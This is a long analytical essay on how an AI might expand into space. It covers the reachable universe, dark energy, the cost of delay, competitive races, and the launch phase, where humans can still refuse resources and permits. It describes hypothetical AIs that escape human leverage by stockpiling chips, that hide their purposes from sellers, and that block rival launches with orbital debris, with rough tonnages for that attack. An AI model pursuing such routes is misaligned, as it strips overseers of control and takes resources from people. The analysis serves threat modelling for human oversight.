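We see no sign of visitors from other civilisations. This could be because civilisations that spread are extremely rare, in which case an AI from Earth would find most galaxies empty. It could equally well be because intergalactic travel is much harder than Armstrong and Sandberg believe, and then the AI could not reach those galaxies. They also consider whether probes have already arrived and are staying hidden. If so, some of the resources that look unowned might have an owner.

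If other civilisations are expanding, we might not get much warning. Ord shows that one spreading at half the speed of light would already be halfway to Earth when we first saw it. An AI from Earth would presumably meet such a civilisation somewhere in between, and a constraint to respect only human boundaries would not protect the aliens from the AI.

### Is dark energy changing?

The limit of 16.5 billion light years depends on dark energy staying constant, and recent observations have raised some doubt about this. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, is mapping galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be separated by one particular distance. Astronomers use this distance as a ruler to work out how space expanded at different times.

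*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from the DESI survey's first three years. The DESI measurements alone fit constant dark energy well. Combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, they fit changing dark energy better, at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a preference this strong only about once in 500 times. Adding data from one of three catalogues of supernovae (exploding stars) gives 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Physicists usually require 5 sigma before claiming a discovery.

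These figures don't allow for unknown errors in the data. According to Mosregtoday's *Иллюзия новой физики*, a Russian news report, Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee found that distances from Pantheon+, one of the supernova catalogues, disagree with DESI's. After they allowed for this, the evidence that dark energy is changing weakened and the data again fitted constant dark energy. They do not claim to have refuted DESI. Other astronomers have more confidence in the result. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The full analysis of DESI's first five years, covering 47 million galaxies and quasars, should follow in 2027, according to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*.

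The effect of a change on the limit depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is exactly −1. Ord explains that if w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies stays finite. If w stays above −1/3, light could reach any number of galaxies. If w stays below −1, the expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and even atoms.

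Abdul Karim and colleagues describe a changing w with the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where w₀ is its value today and wₐ determines how it changes as space expands. With one of the supernova catalogues, the best fit is about w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.86. If one extends the formula into the future, w rises above −1/3 once distances are about 50% greater than today. With the other two catalogues, this happens when distances are about 30% or 80% greater. Dark energy would then thin out until gravity slowed the expansion, and the integral for χ would grow without limit. Taken literally, the formula implies that an AI could eventually reach any galaxy.

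But there is little reason to take the formula literally so far into the future. It does not come from a theory of what dark energy is. Abdul Karim and colleagues use it because it can approximate many such theories, and they fitted it to observations of the past. Two theories could agree with all these observations and still predict very different futures.

Even if there were no limit on how far an AI could travel, its resources might still be limited. Ord expects that it would eventually meet other expanding civilisations on every side, and that the matter in most of the places it could reach might decay before it arrived.

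## What is lost by waiting

An AI that waits before setting out for other galaxies loses some of them for good, because the expansion of space carries them out of reach. It also loses the light that stars give off in the meantime, and rivals who didn't wait may take places it wanted. These losses differ enormously in size, though people often treat them as one. Each year of waiting loses very little to expansion and wasted starlight, but a rival could take nearly everything.

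### How fast the reachable universe shrinks

The limit χ is the total comoving distance that light leaving Earth now would cover over all future years. Light that leaves a year later misses the first year's travel. Comoving and actual distances are the same today, so that year's travel is one light-year, and χ shrinks by that amount. Ord uses a diagram that plots time against comoving distance. On it, a ray that leaves a year late follows a copy of the first ray's curve, shifted back by one light-year, and never catches up.

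The reachable region is a ball, so its volume is proportional to χ³. When the radius of a ball shrinks by a tiny fraction, its volume shrinks by three times that fraction. With χ at 16.5 billion light-years, the share of the volume lost per year is

3c/χ = 3/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

The table applies this rate to longer delays, using Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies.

| Delay | Share of the reachable volume lost | Galaxies lost |
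|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 or 4 |
| 100 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | about 360 |
| 10,000 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | about 36,000 |
| 1 million years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 3.6 million |

Even waiting a million years, more than three times as long as our species has existed, would lose less than 0.02 per cent. Losing one per cent would take about 55 million years. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the annual loss at "about one part in five billion", a rounded form of the one part in 5.5 billion calculated here. He concludes that the loss is too slow to justify a desperate rush for intergalactic travel.

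The share lost doesn't depend on the probes' speed v, as long as it is constant. A probe can reach a distance of (v/c)χ, and each year of delay shortens its journey by the distance it covers in a year. The share lost per year is then 3v divided by (v/c)χ, and v cancels out. For instance, a probe at half the speed of light gets half as far as light but loses only half a light-year for each year of delay.

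Probes that coast lose speed as space expands, so the result holds only approximately for them. At any given date, expansion has slowed a later probe less than an earlier one, which partly makes up for its late start. For probes launched at half the speed of light, the loss is about 1.7 parts in ten billion per year instead of 1.8.

The same loss sounds much worse in absolute terms. About 160 billion stars pass out of reach every year, or roughly 5,000 per second, according to Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*. This agrees with the table, since losing 1.8 parts in ten billion of Ord's lowest estimate of 10²¹ reachable stars means losing 180 billion.

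The rate will stay close to its present value for a very long time. Once distances double every 12 billion years, as the standard model predicts, the reachable volume will halve every 4 billion years. Ord calculates that our Local Group of galaxies will be cut off from all others in about 150 billion years. If dark energy is fading instead, as some of the DESI results suggest, galaxies might never pass out of reach, and even less would be lost by waiting.

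### Starlight that nobody uses

Stars also give off energy while an AI waits. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so each year of delay wastes about one part in ten billion of its lifetime output. Smaller stars last much longer, so they lose a smaller share each year. If an AI can use only starlight, this loss is about half as large as the loss of galaxies.

If the AI can turn matter itself into energy, the starlight wasted while it waits hardly matters. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a typical star gives off about 0.07% of its mass as energy over its whole life. Spread over ten billion years, that is about 7 parts in a hundred trillion per year, less than 1/2,500 of the rate at which galaxies are lost.

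The two losses together come to about 2.8 parts in ten billion per year, using the larger figure for starlight. An AI that waited a century would therefore lose less than three parts in a hundred million of what it could have had.

### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the best-known estimate of what delay costs in human lives. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which ours belongs, and supposes that it has 10¹³ stars. He takes from earlier work the estimates that each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷. The stars could then support

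10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate of more than 10¹³ lives lost per second, which assumes ten billion biological people around an average star.

Bostrom concludes that making sure colonisation eventually happens matters more than making it happen sooner. These numbers seem to support developing technology as fast as possible, if bringing colonisation forward by one second adds 10²⁹ lives. But colonisation may never happen if people go extinct or permanently ruin their prospects. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a minute share of the total, while a catastrophe loses all of it. He estimates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten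 million years, since ten million years is one per cent of a billion.

One can see the trade-off by writing p for the chance of success without waiting, p′ for the chance after waiting D years, and λ for the share lost per year. Waiting is better if

p′(1 − λD) > p

The number of lives at stake doesn't appear in this inequality because it multiplies both sides and cancels. Someone who cares about every lost star can therefore still accept the delay. With λ at 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, waiting a century is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of success by at least about 1.00000003. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to wait if waiting doesn't improve that chance.

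*Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the subject, notes that writers who cite Bostrom often use his phrase to mean the value lost if expansion fails or goes badly, which could be all of it. Bostrom's per-second figure measures only the value lost by starting late.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose lives count. It holds for a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, whenever they occur. He also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. She would want people alive today to survive long enough to enjoy what space offers. She therefore has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age if technology develops slowly.

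People could lose a great deal if deliberation about space took a century, since nearly everyone who took part in the early discussions would die before anyone acted on the result. However, deliberating about asteroids wouldn't require anyone to delay medicine. If an AI sold people treatments that kept them alive, they could argue about the asteroid belt for much longer and still live to see the result.

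### A patient AI's reasons to wait

An AI that wanted the stars for itself could reason much as Bostrom does. In the earlier example of an AI that expands peacefully, people had a 10% chance of stopping it and leaving it with nothing. Suppose a century of negotiation would lower that chance to 9.99999%. The AI's chance of success would rise by only one in ten million, but that would be worth more to it than the galaxies and starlight it would lose in that century.

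Waiting requires patience. An AI that valued each year 1% less than the year before would regard a century's delay as losing about 63% of everything it wanted. The loss comes entirely from its preferences, since almost all of the galaxies would still be there.

A patient AI might also dislike what people decide. If it expected to take nearly all the asteroids by acting now but only half after a negotiation, it would give up almost half of them by asking. It would still lose almost nothing from the century of delay itself. If an AI with no rivals to worry about refused to wait, it would therefore show that it either was impatient or expected the deliberation to go against it.

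### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues think that an advanced civilisation might have a reason to put off using its resources for far longer than a century. They were trying to explain why we see no aliens. Their *aestivation hypothesis* is that older civilisations have already spread through space and are now mostly inactive, waiting for the universe to cool. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer, as some animals do.)

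The argument rests on the minimum energy for erasing a bit, which Landauer's principle gives as

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Even computers that can run their steps backwards have to correct errors, and this eventually means erasing something. The coldest surroundings generally available are the cosmic background radiation, now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, its temperature will stop falling at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. Each unit of energy could then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today.

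By this reckoning, the Earth's mass alone, saved and converted to energy at the end, would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe now. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that real machines would do worse. Once the universe cools to about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, in some 270 billion years, errors would come mainly from quantum effects, and further cooling would help less. Waiting until then would still multiply the possible computation by several hundred million.

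Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that nobody needs to wait. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer. Sandberg and colleagues assume that this entropy has to go into the background radiation, but Bennett and colleagues point out that today's universe is full of other places to put it.

For example, take a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasure and move the computer's entropy into the cold rock. This can continue until the rocks reach the same temperature. If S is their total entropy at the start and Sₘₐₓ is the most they could hold with the same energy, the number of bits that this can erase is

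N = (Sₘₐₓ − S)/ln 2

with entropy in units that set k to 1. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear in the formula, so a civilisation that uses the rocks today erases as many bits as one that waits a trillion years.

Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting would become worthwhile only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every temperature difference and other source of order within it. Until then, the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to take more matter. With a little insulating material, a civilisation could wall off some of the background radiation and use it, like a cold rock, to absorb waste heat. Even burnt-out, inert matter would be useful for this. They used a simplified model because Sandberg and colleagues hadn't specified one, and they warn that a realistic treatment of the expanding universe might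 overturn both sides' conclusions.

The rebuttal seems right about the present universe, which is far from a uniform temperature. But the disagreement matters less than it appears to for people who share the universe with an AI, because in the aestivation hypothesis the civilisation expands before it goes to sleep. It also leaves machines to guard its territory, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that these might forbid younger civilisations to launch self-replicating probes. An AI that followed this strategy would wait a very long time to use the stars but would still want to control them early. An AI has a reason to take as much as it can on either view, but neither view gives it a reason to begin this century rather than the next.

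### Why rivals create haste

Competition from distant aliens would add little to what is lost by waiting a century. Suppose another civilisation is spreading towards us from a billion light-years away at nearly the speed of light, and our probes travel at the same speed. If our probes leave a century late, they meet the other civilisation about 50 light-years closer to Earth. This loss is negligible compared with the half a billion light-years or so that they would still cover.

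Waiting is riskier when the AI has a rival in the solar system. Suppose two AIs, built by different companies, both want the asteroid belt, and one agrees to wait a century while humanity deliberates. If the other starts mining, it could take the whole belt before the century is over. If that would leave the AI that waited with nothing, even a 1% chance of it outweighs the loss of galaxies and starlight by a factor of more than 300,000.

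The two AIs might race even if both are patient. Suppose they would get 50 units each if both waited. If both raced, they would burn a fifth of the resources and get 40 each. If only one raced, it would get 99 and the other would get 1. Each AI then gets more by racing, whatever the other does. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. A boundary constraint doesn't remove the dilemma, because both AIs can race without touching anything that belongs to the other.

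For far-off galaxies, a head start matters less than speed. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. If one AI's probes leave a century early at close to the speed of light, a second AI can get there first with probes only 0.004% faster. For more distant galaxies, an even smaller advantage would be enough. The second AI therefore has a reason to use enormous energy for a tiny increase in speed, and so does the first if it expects this.

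In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models where such a race might lead. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up an industry and send out "seeds" to settle other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists who stop to enjoy their resources fall behind. Eventually, the frontier consists only of those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. They put so much into speed that on average only one of the seeds they launch from each oasis survives to settle another. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

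In two cases he analyses, though, colonists bent on winning wouldn't launch their seeds until growth at home had slowed. An industry that is still doubling quickly can send more seeds or faster ones if it waits. In those cases, rivalry would lead an AI to build as fast as possible in the solar system and leave for the stars later.

An AI that cares about more than expansion could still win the race. One that wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people could travel as fast as one that wanted only to spread, and start making people happy once there was nowhere left to expand. The instructions for doing so would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. The reachable universe is also finite, so tiny differences in speed have less time to add up. But such an AI would have to race at first, and it couldn't give humanity a century to think without falling behind.

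The outcome Hanson describes depends on his assumption that nobody coordinates. Hanson (2008) later wrote that how our descendants treat their environment will depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour "during a crucial era". If every AI and every country had to wait, and each could check that the others were waiting, a patient AI would lose almost nothing by agreeing. It might welcome a binding delay, because a race would use up resources that it wanted.

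Forethought has proposed one way to enforce such rules far from Earth. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", which would keep control of any colony the probe founded. It would stop the colonists from launching probes that lacked a nightwatchman or broke rules against wasteful racing. Forethought suggests that the first probes might have to wait while people decide on these rules, and that settlement might also wait until technology is close to its limits, when people would know better what dangers to guard against. Over a wait of ten thousand years, the expansion of space would put about two millionths of the currently reachable universe out of reach.

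The proposal has a serious risk of its own, because all the nightwatchmen might share a flaw or enforce a bad rule that nobody could change. It also works only if no probe escapes before the rules are ready. A probe already travelling at 99% of the speed of light would be extremely hard to catch, so someone would have to prevent the launch, which is easiest while rockets still leave from land that people own.

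## The launch from Earth, where the AI needs what humans own

People can stop an AI's plans for space most easily during the launch phase, because nearly everything the first launch requires belongs to somebody. An AI that obeys a boundary constraint must buy, hire or apply for the land, factories, chips, power, rockets, radio frequencies and permission to fly, and somebody can refuse at every step.

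### Who has to agree

The AI needs its developer's permission to leave Earth before it spends any money on a launch. The developer owns the computers the AI runs on and its weights, the file of trained numbers that makes it the system it is. If the AI copied that file onto a computer bound for the Moon without permission, it would be taking the developer's property. So the developer has to send the AI or release it.

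The AI also has to earn and keep money. Customers who buy its engineering designs normally pay its developer, and an AI can't ordinarily open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name. A person or company therefore has to hold the money, and can stop the payments. A company could also adopt the AI's plans as its own and buy rockets on the AI's advice. Its directors could still refuse, though they might not often do so if the AI's earlier advice had made them rich.

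A launch company can turn away any customer, but an AI whose owner builds rockets needs consent from one fewer outside party. SpaceX sells launches and is also relying on AI for its future growth, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

The launch would also need a government's approval, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage that a launched object causes to other states and their people if it launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility. This gives a government a financial reason to ask whether a rocket might fall on a neighbour's city, but not to ask who will control the asteroid belt in 2150, because taking an unowned asteroid damages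 nobody's property.

The United States divides permission for a launch among several agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and can block a payload that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy interests. The national security ground is probably broad enough to block a factory that could copy itself. The Federal Communications Commission assigns radio frequencies.

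One country's refusal may not be enough to prevent a launch. Suppose ten countries could launch the AI's machines, and each has an independent 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is about 11%. Unless governments agree to act together, any one of them could allow the launch.

### How large a seed would have to be

The AI's first cargo would be a *seed factory*, the smallest set of machines that could build copies of itself from material found in space. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports a detailed NASA study of the idea from the summer of 1980. The team imagined landing 100 tons of machinery on the Moon. The machinery would use only local materials and established processing methods to grow into a factory that could make products and further factories. People would control it remotely and improve the design from one copy to the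 next.

The mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could copy itself. It follows instructions on a tape to build a second machine out of spare parts, then copies the tape into it. Some people doubted that a machine could copy itself, because an assembly line can make cars but cars can't make an assembly line. Others worried that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's design had already avoided this second problem, because the machine copies the tape directly and so the tape doesn't have to describe itself.

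Von Neumann's machine had ready-made parts to choose from, but a factory on the Moon would have to make its parts from dust. Engineers call this the problem of *closure*, meaning whether a factory can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. If a factory can make everything except one kind of bearing, it still depends on Earth for those bearings.

The team assumed the figure of 100 tons, partly because NASA could foreseeably land that much on the Moon, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. It is therefore not an estimate of the smallest mass that would work. Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* reports that another group working in 1980 arrived at 37 tons. That group's six-ton chemical plant would process 60 tons of material in three months, enough for a machine shop to make a second plant, a second machine shop and another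 electromagnetic launcher in 90 days.

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposed starting with less. Its model, first published in 2013, begins with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that can't copy itself, including excavators, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three robots that people on Earth operate. These build a second generation that is cruder than the first and 2.5 times as heavy, because the early lunar alloys are poor. Later generations improve until the sixth can make everything it needs.

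Electronics take the longest to produce entirely on the Moon. In the baseline plan, lunar industry makes 90% of its electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and all of them in the sixth. Until then, rockets have to bring the rest from Earth.

Metzger and colleagues calculate that 41 tonnes landed on the Moon would grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry with up to 100,000 robots, if each generation takes two years. If the factories run at half speed, only 12 tonnes have to land, but they grow into just 156 tonnes of industry and 60 robots. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things as expected, the landed mass rises to 83 tonnes, because Earth has to send more robots early.

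They describe the model as very rough, and its results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. The fast case requires each printer to make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15. At that speed, each generation could take ten years to make the next, and reaching the sixth could take half a century. The team expected casting and other methods to close the gap. Growth also falls more than tenfold if the solar cells get enough sunlight to work only 40% of the time instead of 70%.

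*Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) revisited the model and judged that bootstrapping might cut launch mass more than tenfold compared with landing a whole factory. It also recommended keeping a crewed outpost nearby. Together, the outpost and hardware development would use less than 30% of the combined civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station.

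Nobody has shown that any of these designs would work. When Metzger and colleagues wrote, NASA had field-tested only basic systems for extracting oxygen from lunar soil, on a Hawaiian volcano. Nobody has built a factory, even on Earth, that makes all its own parts from raw rock, and making chips requires some of the heaviest and most delicate equipment in industry. A much more capable AI might find a lighter design, perhaps something like the 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg imagine. Or it might find that a factory able to make all its own parts needs thousands of tonnes of equipment.

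### What the launch would cost

Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram on the Moon requires lifting four kilograms to low Earth orbit. They used a launch price of about $10,000 per kilogram, which was typical around 2010. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) uses a rough current price of $1,000 per kilogram.

| Seed | Mass landed | Launch cost at $10,000/kg | Launch cost at $1,000/kg |
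|---|---|---|---|
| Metzger and colleagues, half speed | 12 tonnes | $480 million | $48 million |
| Space Studies Institute | 37 tonnes | $1.5 billion | $148 million |
| Metzger and colleagues, full speed | 41 tonnes | $1.6 billion | $164 million |
| Metzger and colleagues, slow robots | 83 tonnes | $3.3 billion | $332 million |
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 100 tonnes | $4 billion | $400 million |

These sums cover only the trip to low orbit. The landers, the development of the machines and the wages of the people operating the robots would probably cost far more.

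Even so, a large AI company could probably afford the attempt. By 2026 the biggest had revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in the $400 million launch cost in about three days. If the whole project cost a hundred times as much as the launch, the total would be $40 billion, which is still less than a year's revenue, though the company couldn't spend all its revenue on the project. Getting permission and building machinery that works look like bigger obstacles than the price of rockets.

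### A million computers in orbit

AI companies already have a reason to send hardware into space, since sunlight there could power their computers almost without interruption. In January 2026, SpaceX filed an application for a million data-centre satellites. A public notice from the FCC (2026) quotes the company calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star, as the AI with the Dyson swarm does.

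SpaceX's March reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), makes the more practical case that abundant solar energy and radiative cooling could meet surging demand for AI computing. The objectors included Amazon's Kuiper Systems, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Their concerns included collisions, satellites that fail before disposal, and casualties.

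The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), it ruled that effects on the environment and on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The astronomers replied that no other licensing agency could take their concerns into account. The FCC assigns radio frequencies, so whether anyone should take a first step towards using the Sun's full power was even further outside its jurisdiction.

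The approval covers only radio links for backup communication, tracking and emergency commands, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, and SpaceX must submit more documents before it deploys satellites outside the debris conditions that the FCC has accepted. SpaceX must have one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* says that SpaceX, in the filing for its stock-market listing, expects the first launches as early as 2028.

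A regulator can also approve only part of a plan. In January 2026 the FCC authorised another 7,500 satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, and deferred its decision on any beyond a total of 15,000. Bloomberg reports that the FCC has yet to decide on an application for orbital data centres from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's company. Blue Origin and SpaceX have many competitors. The Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, five of them American.

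SpaceX's plan is for a million new satellites, compared with about 17,000 operating today. If each weighed half a tonne, they would total 500,000 tonnes, about 250 times the payload that all countries together launched in 2024. Factories on Earth would have to build every satellite and every replacement, so an AI running on the satellites would still depend on Earth and would not have left the launch phase. But the rockets built to launch them could carry a seed factory with hardly any change to the schedule.

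### Prices, secrets and sellers who don't understand

The AI may buy what it needs, but its purchases affect people who aren't part of the deal. Suppose a university plans to launch a small telescope for $5 million, and the AI's orders push the price up to $10 million, which the university can't afford. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a harm that reaches people only through prices. Nobody has touched the university's property or broken a contract with it, so a boundary constraint permits the AI to outbid it.

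A seed factory would probably have little effect on launch prices. Even the 100-tonne design needs only 400 tonnes in low orbit, a fifth of the payload launched in 2024. The AI's demand for electricity before the launch could matter much more. If its data centres doubled the price of power, some households might be unable to heat their homes, even though the AI had only paid the asking price. Davidad's clause on baseline access to resources could forbid this, but his boundaries alone would not.

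People can also respond by voting. CBS News reports that in the 2026 midterm elections, American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres, which many communities blame for noise and for using up electricity and water. If the constraint protects institutions as well as bodies and property, an AI must obey such votes. Moving the computers into orbit would relieve the local power grid but also remove them from the control that voters had just gained.

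Secrecy is harder to judge. If an AI tells a launch company that its cargo is a weather satellite when it is really a seed factory, it has obtained the launch by fraud, which nearly every theory of property condemns. But an AI that says nothing is doing what buyers often do. If Rosa sells a field to a stranger who doesn't mention that he has found oil under it, many legal systems would let the sale stand, even though she might have asked for more had she known.

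The AI's silence seems worse if Rosa would have refused to sell at any price had she known that her field would become the launch site for a machine that will take the asteroid belt. A strict constraint could require the AI to disclose any purpose that it expects would make the seller refuse. This requirement would be more practical for an AI than for a human buyer, because the AI could predict a refusal far better.

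Inspecting a payload is not enough to replace disclosure of its purpose. Forethought notes that companies inspect payloads carefully, mainly to make sure that a satellite works and won't endanger the launch, but guesses that someone could still hide a destructive device too easily. A seed factory might pass inspection without hiding anything, because nothing in it would explode and an inspector might take its excavators and 3D printers for an ambitious mining project.

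Even full disclosure may not produce understanding. The AI could tell a launch company's directors that its machines will eventually surround the Sun, and they might treat this as a slogan. In medicine, a patient's signed consent is valid only if she understands what the surgeon will do. Ordinary sales have no such standard, and a shop can sell on credit without checking that its customers understand compound interest. A constraint that relied on ordinary sales law would let the AI benefit from the directors' disbelief.

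If the AI persuades the directors to accept the deal, its words reach them through their ears, so they don't count as infiltration under Critch's measure. But our ordinary model of a person predicts that they will reject some offers, so a sales pitch that no human could refuse might fail Davidad's test.

Requiring informed consent to everything that will follow in space might not solve these problems, because the directors can only consent on their company's behalf. The people who might lose most are those who would have mined the asteroids later, and many of them aren't born yet. If Narveson is right that nobody has any prior claim on unowned things, the AI doesn't need these people's consent. But if everyone has an equal claim, the directors' consent covers the rocket and not the asteroids. Requiring everyone's agreement would give each of eight billion people a veto, so human mining companies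 could never launch anything either.

A licensing authority could require every applicant to say whether its payload can copy itself, how many copies it will build, and who can stop it. These are the most important facts, and a regulator can understand them without understanding the design. The authority could also attach conditions, such as a limit on the number of copies. At present, a chip supplier, a rocket company and several agencies can each reasonably approve their own part without anyone having considered the whole project.

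### When people lose their leverage

People keep some control over the AI after lift-off. In the model from Metzger and colleagues, the lunar factory needs electronics from Earth through five generations, and in the early ones it also needs people on Earth to operate the robots. A government that regretted the launch could stop the next shipment.

Each first-generation robot weighs 150 kilograms, including 15 kilograms of electronics. If Earth still supplied all the electronics, a million robots would need 15,000 tonnes of them, which would cost $60 billion to land on the Moon at the lower launch price in the table. Once the lunar factory makes 99% of the electronics, the shipment falls to 150 tonnes, and people can delay the factory only by withholding that shipment. When the factory can make the remaining 1% as well, people can no longer delay it by withholding supplies.

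If each generation takes two years, this happens a little over a decade after the first landing. The AI could bring the date forward by stockpiling chips while suppliers were still willing to sell them. Anyone who wanted to keep some control would therefore have to limit how many spare parts the AI could buy as well as what it could launch.

People would still have some control over what the AI left behind, such as its data centres and bank accounts, but its operations in space would no longer depend on them. A promise might bind it for longer. Suppose the AI gets its launch licence by agreeing to leave half the asteroid belt alone. If its constraint treats breaking an agreement as a violation, the promise still binds it once the factory needs nothing from Earth. People would need to get such a promise while they can still refuse the licence, because an AI that already has everything it needs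 has no reason to promise anything. The same applies to a human company, except that its later owners might find it easier to break the promise.

### Could the first to leave stop others following?

An AI that had left could get more of the solar system if nobody else could launch. In Forethought's study, Fin Moorhouse examines whether someone could arrange this by filling Earth's orbit with debris. The expected number of fatal collisions during one launch is

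E = nσvT

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ is the area the rocket presents to them, v is their speed relative to the rocket, and T is the time it spends among them. The chance of getting through is e⁻ᴱ. Moorhouse estimates that E is now about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one lost rocket in two million launches. He considers the risk to a launch much lower than the risk to a satellite, because a rocket leaving Earth passes through the fragments in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays among them for years.

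Debris could build up without anyone intending it. Collisions create fragments that cause more collisions, and in the worst case, known as Kessler syndrome, this continues even if launches stop. In Moorhouse's simplest model, the number of objects N changes at the rate

L − λN + βN²

where L is the number of objects launched per year, λ is the share that fall or are steered out of orbit, and β measures how readily pairs of objects collide and break up. With λ at 0.05 and β at one in a million, the runaway begins at λ/β, or 50,000 objects. SpaceX's million satellites would be twenty times that number, so they would have to avoid collisions far better than today's objects do. Moorhouse calls the model tentative and expects that the true limits are higher. His "wild guess" is a 25% chance of a runaway by the end of the century.

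Even a severe runaway would not trap anyone on Earth. Under very pessimistic assumptions, Moorhouse gets E = 0.25, which means 78% of rockets would get through and each successful launch would cost about 28% more. Satellites would fare far worse because they couldn't leave the danger zone.

Someone who deliberately released millimetre-sized grains of sand or metal could do more damage. At E = 10, about 15,000 rockets would have to launch before one was likely to survive, and at E = 100 no realistic number of launches would be enough. Moorhouse estimates that these two cases would require around 6,000 and 60,000 tonnes of debris, but his formula gives ten times as much, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes. He also uses the distance the rocket climbs instead of the distance it travels relative to the fast-moving grains, which is about five times as long and so reduces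 the debris needed. With both corrections, the amounts are about 12,000 and 120,000 tonnes, which would cost $12 billion and $120 billion to launch at $1,000 per kilogram.

Those figures assume that every grain is the ideal size and that every hit destroys the rocket. Moorhouse thinks the real requirement might be ten to a thousand times greater. Small debris also falls out of orbit within days to months at some altitudes, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it.

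Shielding would help the rockets more than extra debris would help the attacker. A thin outer sheet can shatter a fragment moving at ten kilometres per second and spread its energy over a wide area of the wall behind. The wall could then be less than a centimetre thick, not much thicker than many rocket tanks already are. If shields stopped 99% of otherwise fatal hits, E would fall from 100 to 1, and about one rocket in three would get through. Without the sheet, the wall would have to be 4.6 centimetres thick, which would add about 75 tonnes to a Falcon 9 that weighs around 30 tonnes without fuel. Moorhouse doesn't know whether an attacker could design grains that get through the sheet intact, but he thinks shielding would more likely than not win in the end.

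An AI with a base on the Moon would have easy access to rock and would be harder to attack. But a rock thrown from the Moon towards Earth swings past and back out unless something slows it down. Repeated passes through the upper atmosphere could slow it over three to six months, but Moorhouse expects that almost all loose sand would burn up or stay in a stretched-out orbit. The AI would therefore need steerable craft to carry the debris, much as it would if it launched from Earth.

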